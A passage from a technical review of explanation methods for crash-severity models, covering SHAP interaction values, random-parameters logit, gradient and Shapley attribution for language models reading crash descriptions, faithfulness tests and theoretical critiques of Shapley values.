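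The study gives the direction of these patterns but not their size, and it shows the combinations without testing them. The five most influential features kept their order when the model was trained without artificial crashes, but a stable ranking of single features is little evidence about pairs. The data include only about 196 severe crashes, so dividing them by type of movement and then by speed leaves few in each group.

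Azim, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Canopy to Collision*, used CatBoost, another gradient-boosting program, to model 2,709 American injury crashes into trees, 54 percent of which were fatal or serious. For drivers who were not speeding, the SHAP values lay between −0.05 and −0.10 in any light. For speeding drivers, they lay between 0.02 and 0.10 in daylight and between 0.10 and 0.27 in darkness. If we take the middle of each range, darkness adds about 0.125 to the effect of speeding on the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.13. This would raise a 50 percent chance of a severe crash to about 53 percent, although Azim, Hossain and colleagues describe the interaction as dramatic.

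Azim and colleagues chose this pair and three others after "several trials of combinations". Their logistic regression has no interaction terms, so they did not test the combination. A test might well have been inconclusive, because the regression's standard error for speeding alone is 0.12 and an interaction normally has a larger one. Boosted models shrink effects, so the true gap could be wider than 0.125, but the dataset is probably too small to show that.

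The paper's plots of road surface show how easily readers can misinterpret several plots without a test. The discussion of the summary plot states that wet roads raise severity, but wet roads have negative values in the interaction plot. The regression also links wet roads to lower severity, with odds of severe injury 1.34 times as high on dry roads. The paper concludes that speeding removes the protection of a wet surface, but the dots for speeding and non-speeding drivers are mixed together on wet roads.

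*Beyond aggregation* (Ullah, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) applies XGBoost and SHAP to 4,358 heavy-truck crashes in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza from 2011 to 2025. Its plots show more crashes with evident or fatal injuries where heavy truck traffic coincides with dense traffic signals or freeways. The study models the number of crashes in each zone, not the severity of a given crash. A count can show a strong interaction even if the risk per truck at each junction never changes, because twice as many trucks passing twice as many junctions have four times as many chances to collide.

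### Random parameters and unrecorded causes

Road-safety statisticians have their own way of letting an effect vary. In an ordinary logit, darkness has one coefficient for all crashes. In a random parameters logit, the coefficient may differ from crash to crash:

βᵢ = β + σ × νᵢ

Here β is the average effect, νᵢ is a random draw for crash i, usually from a standard normal distribution, and σ is the spread of the effect. The software estimates β and σ by averaging the ordinary logit's probabilities over many simulated draws. If σ cannot be distinguished from zero, the analyst goes back to a single coefficient. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) gives the usual reason for including σ, which is that unobserved characteristics of drivers, vehicles and circumstances change a factor's effect, and a constant coefficient can mask that variation. Multilevel models similarly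 let effects differ between groups, such as roads.

SHAP shows how the effect of a recorded factor varies with other recorded factors. Two crashes with identical records always get identical SHAP values, even if one driver was frail and the other athletic. A random parameters logit allows for such unrecorded differences, but it estimates only how widely the effect varies, not what causes the variation.

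Zawad, Almannaa and Alkahtani (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing fatalities and injuries in animal-vehicle crashes*, used both on 1,403 Saudi crashes, 88 percent of them with camels. Just over half the crashes caused injury or death. Their logit had one random parameter, the effect of a road having two lanes in each direction rather than one. Its mean was −0.33 and its standard deviation 3.81, so two lanes raised the probability of injury in 47 percent of cases and lowered it in the rest. They suggest that traffic volume or grazing areas could explain the difference.

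They then trained CatBoost on the 11 variables that were significant in the logit. In both the SHAP plots and the logit, damaged pavement, curves and camels went with worse injuries, while heavy trucks and three-lane roads went with milder ones. Some of this agreement comes from the study design, because both models used the same crashes and the logit results determined which variables went into CatBoost. The CatBoost model was also weak, with a ROC-AUC of 0.63.

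In the SHAP plots, severe crashes on two-lane roads were more common when the road was long, while short roads had mixed outcomes. Road length, a recorded factor, may therefore explain some of the variation that the logit had treated as random. The logit's single coefficient for length is negative and implies that an extra 100 km multiplies the odds of injury by 0.69, but in the SHAP plots the pattern differed by road type. Crashes on undivided roads were worse when the road was shorter than 70 km, while crashes on freeways were worse when it was longer than 130 km. Zawad and colleagues did not add these combinations to the logit to test them.

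The evidence for the random parameter is weak. The p-value is 0.052 for the test of whether its spread differs from zero and 0.099 for the test of the whole model against an ordinary logit. The estimate is also hard to believe, because it implies that a second lane multiplies the odds of injury by more than 32 in a sixth of crashes and divides them by more than 60 in another sixth.

Each crash happens once, on one road, so the data don't include how it would have ended on another, and the model has to estimate the spread indirectly. In the model, a wide spread also shrinks the effects of all the other factors on two-lane roads, in this case to roughly 40 percent of their size elsewhere. A large σ may therefore mean that recorded factors matter less on two-lane roads, an interaction that SHAP could also find, rather than that unrecorded factors affect severity there.

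Some models combine the two ideas by letting recorded factors shift the average of a random parameter. In *Cyclist crash severity modeling*, Scarano, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) used XGBoost and SHAP to reduce the number of variables, then fitted such a model to British cyclist crashes from 2016 to 2019. They found that two factors had random effects on serious injury, a cyclist aged 17 or under and an overtaking manoeuvre by the other vehicle. They then used SHAP again to examine how these two factors interacted with the others.

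### What it costs to look for pairs

Tree software computes interaction values by running TreeSHAP once for each feature. For a model with 30 features and 400 trees, each with 256 leaves and a depth of eight, that takes about 200 million steps per crash, compared with 6.6 million for a single run. A faster method in *GPUTreeShap* (2020) multiplies the steps in a single run by the depth of the trees instead of the number of features, which would cut the total to about 52 million. But nobody could read all the results for the Ohio data, whose roughly 4,000 columns would form eight million pairs for every vehicle.

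There is little data on rare pairs of factors. If two unrelated factors each appear in 3 percent of 10,000 crashes, about nine crashes have both, and perhaps one of those is severe. Such a pair would also rank low by mean absolute interaction value. Suppose a model adds γ to the log-odds when both factors are present. The mean absolute interaction value is then 0.0034 × γ for these two factors, compared with 0.25 × γ for two factors that each appear in half of the crashes. In the nine crashes with both rare factors, however, the interaction value is 0.94 × γ.

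SHAP software also gives no standard errors by default. *A Hybrid Approach to Investigating Factors Associated with Crash Injury Severity* (2025), a French study, describes its own SHAP findings as "inherently model-dependent" and adds a logit model for that reason. Without an error estimate, it is hard to interpret results such as Xiao and Duan's for property loss, where the SHAP values for drink-driving are negative at weekends and positive on Mondays.

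Analysts can test interactions, though it takes more work. Friedman and Popescu's approach, described in *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017), is to create artificial datasets without interactions, fit the model to each, and see how large H becomes by chance. The same approach should work for SHAP interaction values. Another option is to find combinations with a flexible model and test them in a regression. In *Mixed Logit Model and Classification Tree to Investigate Cyclists Crash Severity* (2025), Scarano, Riccardi and colleagues used a single decision tree to find interactions in 72,363 British crashes and a random parameters (mixed) logit to test them. The two steps should use different crashes, because a pair chosen for standing out in one set of records will tend to look significant in those same records.

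## Attribution for neural networks that read crash reports

The methods described so far need a table with fixed columns, but police officers also describe crashes in their own words. These narratives can record details the form has no box for, such as the order of events. According to *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), researchers first searched narratives with keyword rules, then sorted them by topic, then trained language models on them. Many now prompt a large language model without training it on crash data.

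Narratives are short and omit much of what the form contains. The Iowa narratives that Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma (2025) studied in *Accuracy is Not Agreement* average 38 words. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) had leading models code crashes from police narratives. The models matched the official record on manner of collision in 53 to 79 percent of cases but on light condition in less than 1 percent, mostly because they returned a code for "no specific category". An officer who has already ticked "dark" on the form has little reason to write it again. If a model reads only the narrative, a low attribution score for darkness may just mean that officers rarely mention it.

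Narratives can also reveal the outcome, because officers write them after the crash and may mention an ambulance or a hospital. *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a model that predicted injury severity from about 750,000 narratives with a ROC-AUC of 0.93. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the narratives included such details.

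*CrashSage* and *TrafficSafe*, two of the most detailed attribution studies of language models in this field, turn coded records into text instead of using officers' prose. One such sentence is "The accident occurred in a work zone, during daylight." The text contains largely the same information as the table, but it can describe any number of vehicles and people, so the analyst does not have to fit each crash into one row. A language model also has general knowledge from its earlier training, such as that motorcycles offer riders little protection.

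### From columns to word pieces

A language model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer of the model updates these numbers using those of the other tokens, and the model then gives every possible next token a probability. To build a severity classifier, researchers fine-tune such a model, training it further on their own examples so that it continues a crash description with a severity label. The label's probability is the model's prediction.

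A description in the *TrafficSafe* study has about 500 tokens, so the Shapley formula would need 2⁵⁰⁰ payoffs for a single crash. Rankings are also harder to produce than for a table, where column 12 always holds the speed limit. The twelfth token of a description might be "dusk" in one crash and part of a street name in another. An analyst who wants an average attribution for "darkness" has to decide which words belong to it.

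### Scoring words by gradient

In *CrashSage*, Zhen and Yang (2025) started with 51,427 crashes in Washington State, of which 3.5 percent were severe (serious or fatal). They kept all 1,779 severe crashes and 2,654 of the others. A template turned each record into text, and LLaMA3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, smoothed the wording. They then fine-tuned the same model to label each crash as severe or not.

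The fine-tuned model labelled 74.0 percent of crashes correctly, compared with 72.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o after seeing two examples and 68.8 percent for LLaMA3-8B without fine-tuning. Always answering "no apparent or minor injury" would score about 60 percent on data with this mix of classes. Zhen and Yang did not compare their model with a regression or a tree ensemble trained on the original table, so it is unclear from their results whether turning records into text helped.

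Their attribution method defines a token's importance as the difference it makes to the probability of the label:

importance of token n = p(label, given the full text) − p(label, given the text without token n)

Calculating this directly would take one run of the model per token. Zhen and Yang estimate it for all tokens at once from the gradient, which measures how fast the probability changes when each number in an embedding changes slightly. If a token's embedding is e₁, e₂, and so on, the estimate is

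importance ≈ (gradient for e₁) × e₁ + (gradient for e₂) × e₂ + …

Gradient-times-input estimates a word's effect by extending the slope of the predicted probability at the actual text in a straight line to the point where the word's embedding is zero. It works well only if the probability changes at a steady rate along that line. Suppose the log-odds of the label are 4, of which one word contributes 3. Removing the word lowers the probability from 98 to 73 percent, a drop of 25 points. The gradient estimate is only 5 points, because the probability curve is almost flat near 98 percent. The method can therefore understate a word's effect most severely when the model is most certain.

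Zhen and Yang then divide each token's score by the highest score in the same crash, multiply by 100, round up, and set results of 1 or less to zero. This removes every token that counted against the label, so the output cannot show, for example, that dry roads made a severe outcome less likely. It also means that, unlike SHAP values, the scores do not add up to the prediction.

Finally, the software merges the scores of word pieces into scores for whole words. The paper does not specify whether it adds them, averages them or takes the highest, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose "motorcycle" is one token with a score of 5, and the milepost "35.42" is three tokens with scores of 3, 1 and 3. Adding gives the milepost 7, which ranks it above the motorcycle. Averaging gives it 2.3 and taking the highest gives it 3, so both rank it below.

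Mileposts do rank surprisingly high in the study. In one of its two worked examples, a motorcycle ran into the back of a car that had stopped in traffic, and the crash was serious or fatal. These are some of the scores:

| Word | Score |
|---|---|
| 35.42 (the milepost) | 4.52 |
| MAINLINE (part of the road's name) | 4.37 |
| 2020 | 3.61 |
| PM | 3.02 |
| motorcycle's | 2.68 |
| intoxication | 2.68 |
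| rear-end | 2.28 |

Zhen and Yang conclude that the model combines many kinds of evidence, much as human experts do. But the attribution scores put the milepost ahead of the motorcycle, which no expert would do. The model may have memorised places, since it went through the same few thousand descriptions 30 times during training. Alternatively, the gradient estimate or the merging rule may have made the scores misleading. The table alone cannot show which explanation is right.

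The word "intoxication" scored highly even though the text said there was no evidence of it. In the study's last step, GPT-4o sorted high-scoring words into categories such as driver behaviour and road design, and a diagram showed which factors appeared together. Alcohol and intoxication were central in the diagram, but some of their links may come from descriptions of sober drivers. The diagram also counts only how often two factors score highly in the same crash. These counts don't measure interaction, so they don't support the paper's suggestion that alcohol and speeding make each other worse.

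### Shapley values for groups of sentences

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a system called *TrafficSafe* in their preprint, *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions*. They used records of 58,903 crashes from Washington and Illinois in 2022. GPT-4o turned the records into paragraphs, and GPT-4 added details from satellite images, such as the number of lanes. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to predict the number of people injured, the type of crash and the severity on a five-level scale. In August 2025, the GitHub account that hosts the project's code released *Puw242/SafeTraffic* (2025), the software for a paper called *SafeTraffic Decision Copilot*. That paper appears to be a later version of the same work, so its figures may differ from the preprint's.

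The table shows the preprint's results for severity. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here averaged over the classes and weighted by class size.

| Model | Washington accuracy | Washington F1 | Illinois accuracy | Illinois F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.628 | 0.549 | 0.430 | 0.338 |
| XGBoost | 0.534 | 0.367 | 0.405 | 0.278 |
| CatBoost | 0.492 | 0.328 | 0.454 | 0.404 |
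| TrafficSafe, 8 billion | 0.640 | 0.634 | 0.578 | 0.571 |
| TrafficSafe, 70 billion | 0.648 | 0.644 | 0.554 | 0.548 |

The language models did better in both states, but in Washington they were only two points more accurate than a random forest. The paper's headline figure, an average F1 improvement of 42 percent, is less reliable. It depends heavily on one task, predicting the type of crash in Washington, where F1 more than doubled. Without this task, the mean improvement over the best baseline is about 24 percent. For the same task, the paper reports an accuracy of 0.740 and an F1 of 0.274 for the random forest. A class-weighted F1 cannot be lower than about 0.63 at that accuracy, so the baselines' scores must come from a different kind of average.

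To explain a prediction, Zhao and colleagues avoid the 2⁵⁰⁰ payoffs by using fewer, larger players:

- The software cuts the description at commas and full stops.
- GPT-4o sorts the pieces into labelled groups, such as driver behaviour, blood alcohol or work zone. There are 14 groups for Washington and 12 for Illinois.
- For a given coalition, the software builds a new prompt from the task instructions and the groups in that coalition, and records the probability the model gives to the label.
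- The Shapley formula divides the total among the groups. Fourteen groups have 16,384 coalitions, so the software estimates the shares from a sample of them.

Removing a sentence here means leaving it out of the prompt without replacing it, whereas SHAP for tabular data fills the removed columns with values from background crashes. In an invented example, the model gives a severe label a probability of 0.10 when it sees only the instructions, 0.50 with a sentence about a drunk driver, 0.15 with a sentence about a work zone, and 0.80 with both. Each sentence's attribution is the average of the increases from adding it first and adding it second. Alcohol gets the average of 0.40 and 0.65, which is 0.525, and the work zone gets the average of 0.05 and 0.30, which is 0.175.

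The shares sum to 0.70, the difference between 0.80 and 0.10. They would sum to the model's confidence, as Zhao and colleagues state they do, only if the label had a probability of zero when the prompt contained no information about the crash. Deleting a sentence can also have a different effect from contradicting it. If the work-zone sentence changed to "The crash did not occur in a work zone", the probability might fall to 0.60, while deleting the sentence lowers it to 0.50. The model was fine-tuned on complete descriptions, so its answers may be erratic when several sentences are missing.

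For one fatal crash in Illinois, the work zone contributed 0.462 and the driver's blood alcohol 0.284. Across serious and fatal crashes, blood alcohol contributed the most, about 25 percent of the total. Work zones contributed 0.03 on average when the driver was sober or untested, and 0.22 when the driver had been drinking. The model's average confidence was 0.44 in the first group and 0.78 in the second. Zhao and colleagues suggest mandatory alcohol testing in work zones.

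Several things weaken that recommendation. Blood alcohol contributed about 0.45 even when it was below the legal limit, which is odd if the model has learned how alcohol affects injuries. Police may be more likely to test drivers after severe crashes, so a recorded reading could partly be a sign of severity. The confidence figures also don't represent real-world risks, because the researchers removed most of the no-injury crashes from their test data.

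The same problem affects the finding that predictions of a fatal crash were right 97.6 percent of the time when the model's confidence was above 0.6. Suppose a model flags half of all fatal crashes and 0.3 percent of the others. If a fifth of the test crashes are fatal, almost 98 percent of its flags are correct. If 0.22 percent are fatal, the actual share in Ohio, only about 27 percent of its flags are correct.

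### A deep network on coded records

A neural network can also read the coded table directly. Xiao and Duan trained one on 9,957 police records from Shaanxi province in China to predict deaths, injuries and property loss together. The three tasks share some layers, so the network can use what it learns about common outcomes when it predicts rare ones. Errors on deaths count most in training.

On data balanced with artificial crashes, the network had an average accuracy of 0.669 and a ROC-AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.598 and 0.672 for LightGBM. On the original data, its ROC-AUC was 0.660. If the test set included artificial crashes, the 0.790 is too high, because artificial crashes resemble the real ones they were made from. On a second dataset, from Addis Ababa, its ROC-AUC was 0.516, barely better than guessing.

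Xiao and Duan also compared four explanation methods. One of them, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the network's output and passes shares of it back through the layers to the inputs. The top-ranked factors were:

| Method | Deaths | Injuries | Property loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | Bad road condition | No alcohol | No alcohol |
| SHAP | High blood alcohol | Vehicle hit a pedestrian | No safety device |
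| Random forest impurity | Driving experience | Road type | Vehicle safety status |
| LIME | Driver aged 29 or under | Driver aged 29 or under | Bad weather |

The four methods do not agree on the top factor for any outcome. The impurity ranking describes a random forest rather than the network, which may explain part of the disagreement. Xiao and Duan call SHAP the most effective because it identifies distinctive predictors, but those predictors can still be wrong.

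### Explanations that a language model writes

All of these scores come from calculations on a model. A language model can also write an explanation in plain English, which is easier to read but a different kind of evidence. Zhu and colleagues used both in RaX-Crash, the New York study.

The study first compared the models as classifiers. XGBoost had an accuracy of 0.78 and logistic regression 0.73. Two small language models, LLaMA 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, read a text summary of each crash and reached 0.59 and 0.50. XGBoost had learned from 20,000 local crashes, while the language models received only a prompt, so the gap is weak evidence of how fine-tuned models such as *TrafficSafe* would perform. XGBoost also classified more than 50,000 crashes a second, compared with tens for the language models.

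Zhu and colleagues therefore kept XGBoost for prediction and used the language models to write explanations, sometimes showing them XGBoost's predicted probabilities. For each test crash, they compared the factors named in the explanation with the three factors that had the largest SHAP values in XGBoost.

| Measure of agreement | LLaMA 3.2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top three SHAP factors that the text named | 67% | 62% |
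| Share of the named factors that were in the SHAP top three | 57% | 50% |
| Combined score (harmonic mean) | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Zhu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the two kinds of explanation emphasise the same factors, but chance could produce much of the agreement. The summaries described about six kinds of information: borough, time of day, pedestrians and cyclists, ages, safety equipment and contributing factors. If the top three SHAP factors were always among these six, naming three or four at random would give a combined score of about 0.54. The SHAP values also describe a different model, XGBoost. A language model has no access to XGBoost's trees, so its text is at best a plausible guess about how they work.

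A language model that explains its own prediction has a similar problem. It writes the explanation as it writes any other text, by choosing tokens that are likely to follow the crash description and the label. People usually blame bad crashes on speed, darkness and missing seat belts, so those words are likely whatever the label depended on. Nothing in this process checks the explanation against the calculation that produced the label. If the *CrashSage* model did rely on mileposts, its explanation would probably still mention that the rider was on a motorcycle. Chen, Xu and colleagues also warn that such explanations can be plausible without reflecting the computation.

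Asking the model to reason before it answers does not solve this, because the label may still depend on details in the crash description that are missing from that reasoning. The written reasoning can also affect the label, sometimes strongly. When Zhen and Yang asked GPT-4o to analyse each crash first, its accuracy fell from 72 to 44 percent.

### The deletion test

An explanation is faithful if it identifies the parts of the input that the prediction depended on. The analyst can check this by deleting those parts, rerunning the model and measuring how far the probability falls. Deleting the same number of random words gives a baseline, since any gap in the text may disturb the model. The figures below are invented.

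| Text given to the model | Probability of a severe crash |
|---|---|
| Full description | 0.80 |
| Without the five words with the highest gradient scores | 0.41 |
| Without five random words, average of 20 draws | 0.74 |
| Without the sentence about darkness, which the model's written explanation gave as the main reason | 0.79 |

Here the gradient scores pass the test, because deleting the highest-scoring words lowers the probability by 39 points, compared with 6 for random words. The written explanation fails, because deleting the sentence about darkness hardly changes the prediction.

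The deletion test suits *CrashSage* particularly well because the study defines a word's importance as the effect of leaving it out. For a 200-word description, running the model 200 more times, leaving out a different word each time, would show whether the gradient estimates are close to the actual effects. *TrafficSafe* already computes its scores from deletions, so passing the same test would be weaker evidence that they are accurate.

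Replacing a detail is often better than deleting it, because the text stays natural. Changing "milepost 35.42" to "milepost 12.10" would show whether the *CrashSage* model uses the location. Chen, Xu and colleagues similarly edited drivers' details to explain their own model, which they had fine-tuned on about 408,000 two-vehicle crashes in Michigan to predict which driver error the police had recorded. Describing one driver as distracted made the model more likely to predict "general unsafe driving", and making a driver a teenager made it more likely to predict speeding and failing to stop in time.

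Replacement would also help with Xiao and Duan's disagreement. An analyst could replace each method's top factor in the same crashes and see which replacement changes the network's prediction most.

Deleting a detail can change the prediction only slightly even when the model uses that detail, because crash descriptions often contain the same information more than once. If the analyst deletes "motorcycle" but leaves "helmet" and "rider", the remaining words still indicate the vehicle type. A fair test has to remove every phrase that gives the same information, which is easier with groups of sentences than with single words.

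## When attributions misdescribe the model

Replacing an input and rerunning the model shows directly whether a prediction depends on it. A SHAP value is less direct, and it can mislead an analyst about the model even when the arithmetic is exact. This can happen with only two features. For example, a model might compute f = 2a and ignore its other input, b, while in the data b always equals a and both average zero. When a and b are both 1, the prediction is 2 and the baseline is 0, so the SHAP values for a and b must sum to 2.

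| Version of SHAP | Share of a | Share of b |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1 |

As in the earlier comparison, interventional SHAP values give credit only to the input the model uses, while conditional values give credit to both inputs because each carries information about the other.

The same happens in the earlier example region, where a 60 mph speed limit and a rural setting always occur together. A model that used only the speed limit would fit every crash as well as one that used only the rural setting, so an analyst cannot tell from the data which of the two matters.

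*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through almost the same example and calls the conditional credit misleading. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view for risk management. They objected that the interventional version tests the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, which can give highly correlated features implausibly large credit.

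The experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* favor interventional values in some settings and conditional values in others. In a lending example, interventional values were the better guide to changing the model's prediction. In gene-activity data, conditional values recovered more of the true features when the model was sparse, meaning it tended to pick one feature from a correlated group. Interventional values did better when the model spread its coefficients over the group, as the ridge regression in the Ohio study does.

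Conditional values have another weakness, which Kumar and colleagues demonstrated by adding a copy of a column. Take the earlier invented crash without the night feature. The baseline risk is 0.10, and it rises to 0.18 with high speed alone, 0.20 with a missing belt alone, and 0.40 with both. Suppose the police form also records belt use a second time, under another name.

| Columns in the data | Speed | No belt | Copy of no belt |
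|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and belt | 0.14 | 0.16 | – |
| Speed, belt and copy | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Adding or removing a copy of a column can move speed from second place to first in a ranking by conditional SHAP values, even though every prediction stays the same. Crash forms contain many near-copies, such as road class and speed limit, so an analyst who uses conditional values has to decide which columns count as separate features. Interventional values don't change if the model ignores the copy.

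### Predictions for impossible crashes

A trained ensemble usually uses both columns, unlike f = 2a. Its interventional values then depend on its arbitrary output for crashes that cannot happen, such as one on a rural road with a 30 mph limit. Suppose half of the crashes in the example region are on rural roads with a 60 mph limit and half are on urban roads with a 30 mph limit. The three models below give the same output for every real crash. All figures are in log-odds.

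| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, 30 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rural, 60 mph | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Urban, 60 mph (never occurs) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Rural, 30 mph (never occurs) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| SHAP value of the 60 mph limit | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| SHAP value of the rural road | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |

In Model 3, the higher speed limit appears to make crashes milder. No crash in the training data supports or contradicts that, because they include neither of the two impossible combinations. Kumar and colleagues give a more general example, a model with one column that is the product of two others. Changing only one of the three almost always produces a case unlike anything in the training data. A crash table has the same problem if it includes traffic, the number of lanes and traffic per lane.

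Someone could also deliberately exploit KernelSHAP's reliance on artificial cases. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, which made the explanations look fair. Nobody has an obvious motive to do this with crash data, but an ordinary ensemble can still behave oddly on artificial cases. Analysts can check for this risk by counting how many of the feature combinations SHAP evaluates, such as noon and darkness, never appear in the records.

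### A positive share does not mean that more is worse

Some of the objections apply even when features are independent. Kumar and colleagues show that if a model multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero, SHAP gives every feature an equal share of the output, whatever its value. Suppose a model's log-odds are speed times vehicle weight, each measured from its average. For a crash with a speed of 3 and a weight of 0.1, the output is 0.3 and each feature gets 0.15. But adding 0.1 to the weight would raise the output by 0.3, while adding 0.1 to the speed would raise it by only 0.01. SHAP interaction values would show that all of the 0.3 is a joint effect, but not this difference in sensitivity.

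In another of their examples, the model has a single input and computes f = 2 − (x − 1)². If x averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the baseline is 0, so a case with x = 1 has a SHAP value of 2. The output is already at its maximum there, so any change in x would lower it, although someone who wants a higher output might take the positive SHAP value as a reason to increase x.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues turned this kind of example into a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They asked whether a user who sees only the attributions can tell how the model behaves near one case, for example whether predicted severity rises or falls with speed around 60 mph. The three invented models below show why this is difficult. Speed is their only feature, the figures are log-odds, and the background is half 30 mph crashes and half 60 mph crashes.

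| Speed | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| 55 mph | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 60 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 mph | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP value at 60 mph | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Models A and B have the same SHAP value, but around 60 mph one model's output rises with speed and the other's falls. Models A and C give identical outputs from 55 to 65 mph but have opposite SHAP values because their outputs differ at 30 mph.

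The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, both of which SHAP has. The shares must sum to the prediction minus the baseline, and in a model without interactions each feature must get the share it would get alone. Bilodeau and colleagues measure how well a user can distinguish two kinds of local behaviour by the chance of recognising each kind, calculated separately for the least favourable model. A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both, a total of 1. They prove that no rule based only on the attributions can guarantee a total above 1.

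It needs two conditions:

- The feature can take a range of values around the case, and some of the background lies outside that range. Speed and age satisfy this, but belt use has only two values and no neighbourhood to ask about.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this. Linear models don't, and for them most attribution methods are correct.

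Like the table, the proof keeps the model unchanged near the case and adjusts it further away until the SHAP value reaches any chosen number.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often attributions for a trained model will mislead. For a simple family of one-feature curves with a random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope of the curve between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard tabular and image datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing both at predicting whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output and at finding features that hardly affected it. LIME and gradients could do better on simple tables.

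The SHAP values are still correct as comparisons. Models A and B do predict a more severe outcome at 60 mph than for the average background crash, which is what +1 means. The error is reading +1 as advice about driving at 65 mph. Logistic regressions without interactions, such as the final Ohio model, don't have this problem. Tree ensembles predict in steps instead of slopes, so they don't exactly meet the theorem's second condition, but an analyst could build the same three models out of steps.

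Analysts can easily check how a small change in one feature affects a prediction without using SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly. For their own reference answers, they made 20 copies of each case and varied one feature by up to 10 percent of its range. For a crash at 60 mph, this would give 20 predictions at nearby speeds.

### Credit for a feature that changes nothing

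Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé judge SHAP by a logical standard. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. The crash model below is adapted from a two-feature example by Létoffé and colleagues.

| Predicted risk | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10% | 10% |
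| Other road | 1% | 13% |

Suppose a model predicts a 10 percent risk of severe injury for any motorway crash, and on other roads 13 percent at night and 1 percent by day. If half of the crashes are on motorways, half happen at night, and the two are independent, the baseline is 8.5 percent. For a night crash on a motorway, the road type alone guarantees the 10 percent prediction, so lighting is logically irrelevant. SHAP nevertheless attributes the whole 1.5-point difference from the baseline to lighting and none of it to road type, because it averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can be fixed. Fixing the motorway adds 1.5 points if it comes first and subtracts 1.5 if it comes second, which averages to zero. Fixing night adds 3 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 1.5.

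The exact zero depends on the even split between day and night. If only 30 percent of crashes happened at night, the motorway would get 0.6 points, and night, the irrelevant feature, would still rank first with 2.1.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, built similar cases from yes/no functions. One has four inputs and outputs 1 only if the fourth input is 1 and exactly two of the first three are 1. When all four are 1, the output is 0, and the first three inputs guarantee that whatever the fourth is. Yet SHAP gives the fourth input 0.17 and each of the others −0.12. They proved that, for any number of features from four upwards, there are functions in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest attribution. Létoffé and colleagues later constructed continuous models with the same kind of fault.

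Existence proofs don't show that such models are common. For six yes/no features, the formula in the 2023 paper guarantees at least 2,047 functions in which an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one, out of about 18 billion billion possible functions. Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds loose and leave the frequency of such functions to future research. They also assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely, which is far from true of crashes.

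The main reply is that SHAP and logical relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a follow-up, acknowledges this reply and answers that it is hard to see what meaning SHAP scores could have that would not mislead people. It adds that early advocates justified Shapley values by the rule that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero. This answer is only half convincing. The rule covers only features that never change the payoff, and lighting does change it on other roads. A night crash on an unknown type of road also has a higher predicted risk than an average crash. But many readers of a chart will take "+1.5 points for night" to mean that the same crash would have a lower predicted risk in daylight, which is false in this model.

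In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) proposed correcting Shapley values by keeping Shapley's rule but changing the payoff, which becomes 1 if the fixed features are enough to guarantee the prediction and 0 if they are not. With this payoff, irrelevant features always score 0. In the motorway example, road type gets 1 and lighting gets 0. In the four-input example, the first three inputs get 1/3 each and the fourth gets 0.

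The repair has drawbacks for crash analysis. The new scores have no sign, so they don't show whether a factor pushes towards severe injury. They also lose most of the information about how large each factor's effect is. In a logistic regression, for example, a missing belt might add 1.5 to the log-odds and a wet road 0.1. An analyst has to fix both to guarantee the exact prediction, so each gets half of the credit. Marques-Silva and colleagues allow a tolerance, and setting it above 0.1 would leave the wet road with no credit, but then the scores depend on the tolerance.

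Checking for a guarantee is also slow for large models, so their software, nuSHAP, checks it only within a sample of cases. If no other case in the sample matches a crash on the fixed features, those features count as sufficient by default. They compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small table of data on iris flowers. They treat the low scores as evidence against SHAP, but two methods that measure different things will often give different results even if both are correct.

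None of these papers examined a crash model. The motorway example needs an interaction in which one feature switches off the effect of another, which a regression without interactions cannot produce on the log-odds scale. An ensemble of deep trees can, so published crash studies do face this risk, though it has not been measured. For a single crash, an analyst can switch night to day, rerun the model and see whether the prediction changes.

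### Age bands and merged categories

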